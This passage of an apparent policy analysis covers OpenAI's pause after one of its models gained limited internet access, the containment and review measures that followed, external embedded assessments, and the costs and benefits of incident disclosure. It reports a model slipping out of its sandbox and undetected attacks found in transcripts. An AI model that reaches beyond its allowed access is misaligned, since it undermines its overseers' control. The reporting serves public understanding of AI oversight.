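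OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

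These reviews could have more influence than a system card. A reviewer who finds the argument for internal use too weak can keep the model in a sealed environment. At that stage the model has no launch date and no customers waiting for it, and the company has spent less on it and has less to lose by stopping. But OpenAI conducts the reviews itself, and a safety case that only its own staff read is open to the objection METR made to Anthropic's February report, that the conclusion may be stronger than the support for it.

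OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a trial in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols provide for a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees, a procedure for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and rules on when the assessors may publish. Assessors on site could examine models that have no card yet. The usefulness of this access will depend largely on the publication rules, since an assessor who must wait until after a launch to publish is in the same position as any other reader.

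Casar and his colleagues asked Anthropic to publish a report on its three incidents, with a complete timeline, the results of its experiments and METR's full findings. They also complained that the company had been unwilling to give members of Congress the information they requested.

All these proposals have drawbacks. Rivals can learn from a public report on an unreleased model how far ahead its developer is, which may push them to hurry. Thieves and foreign governments can learn which weights are worth stealing. If the report describes an unsolved weakness in a safeguard, it also helps anyone who wants to exploit it. Confidential reports to a regulator avoid most of these problems, but then the public has to trust the regulator to read them and act. A team that must write a full safety case before every training run will also start fewer runs. OpenAI's critics would welcome that, though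 its competitors might take advantage of it.

Disclosure may also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic's search of its files led to a more pessimistic rating, unfavourable headlines and two letters from Congress, and a company that had never searched would have had nothing to report. The order of events suggests that one company's disclosure can also prompt another to search. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI made its own failure public, and found attacks that had gone unnoticed since April.
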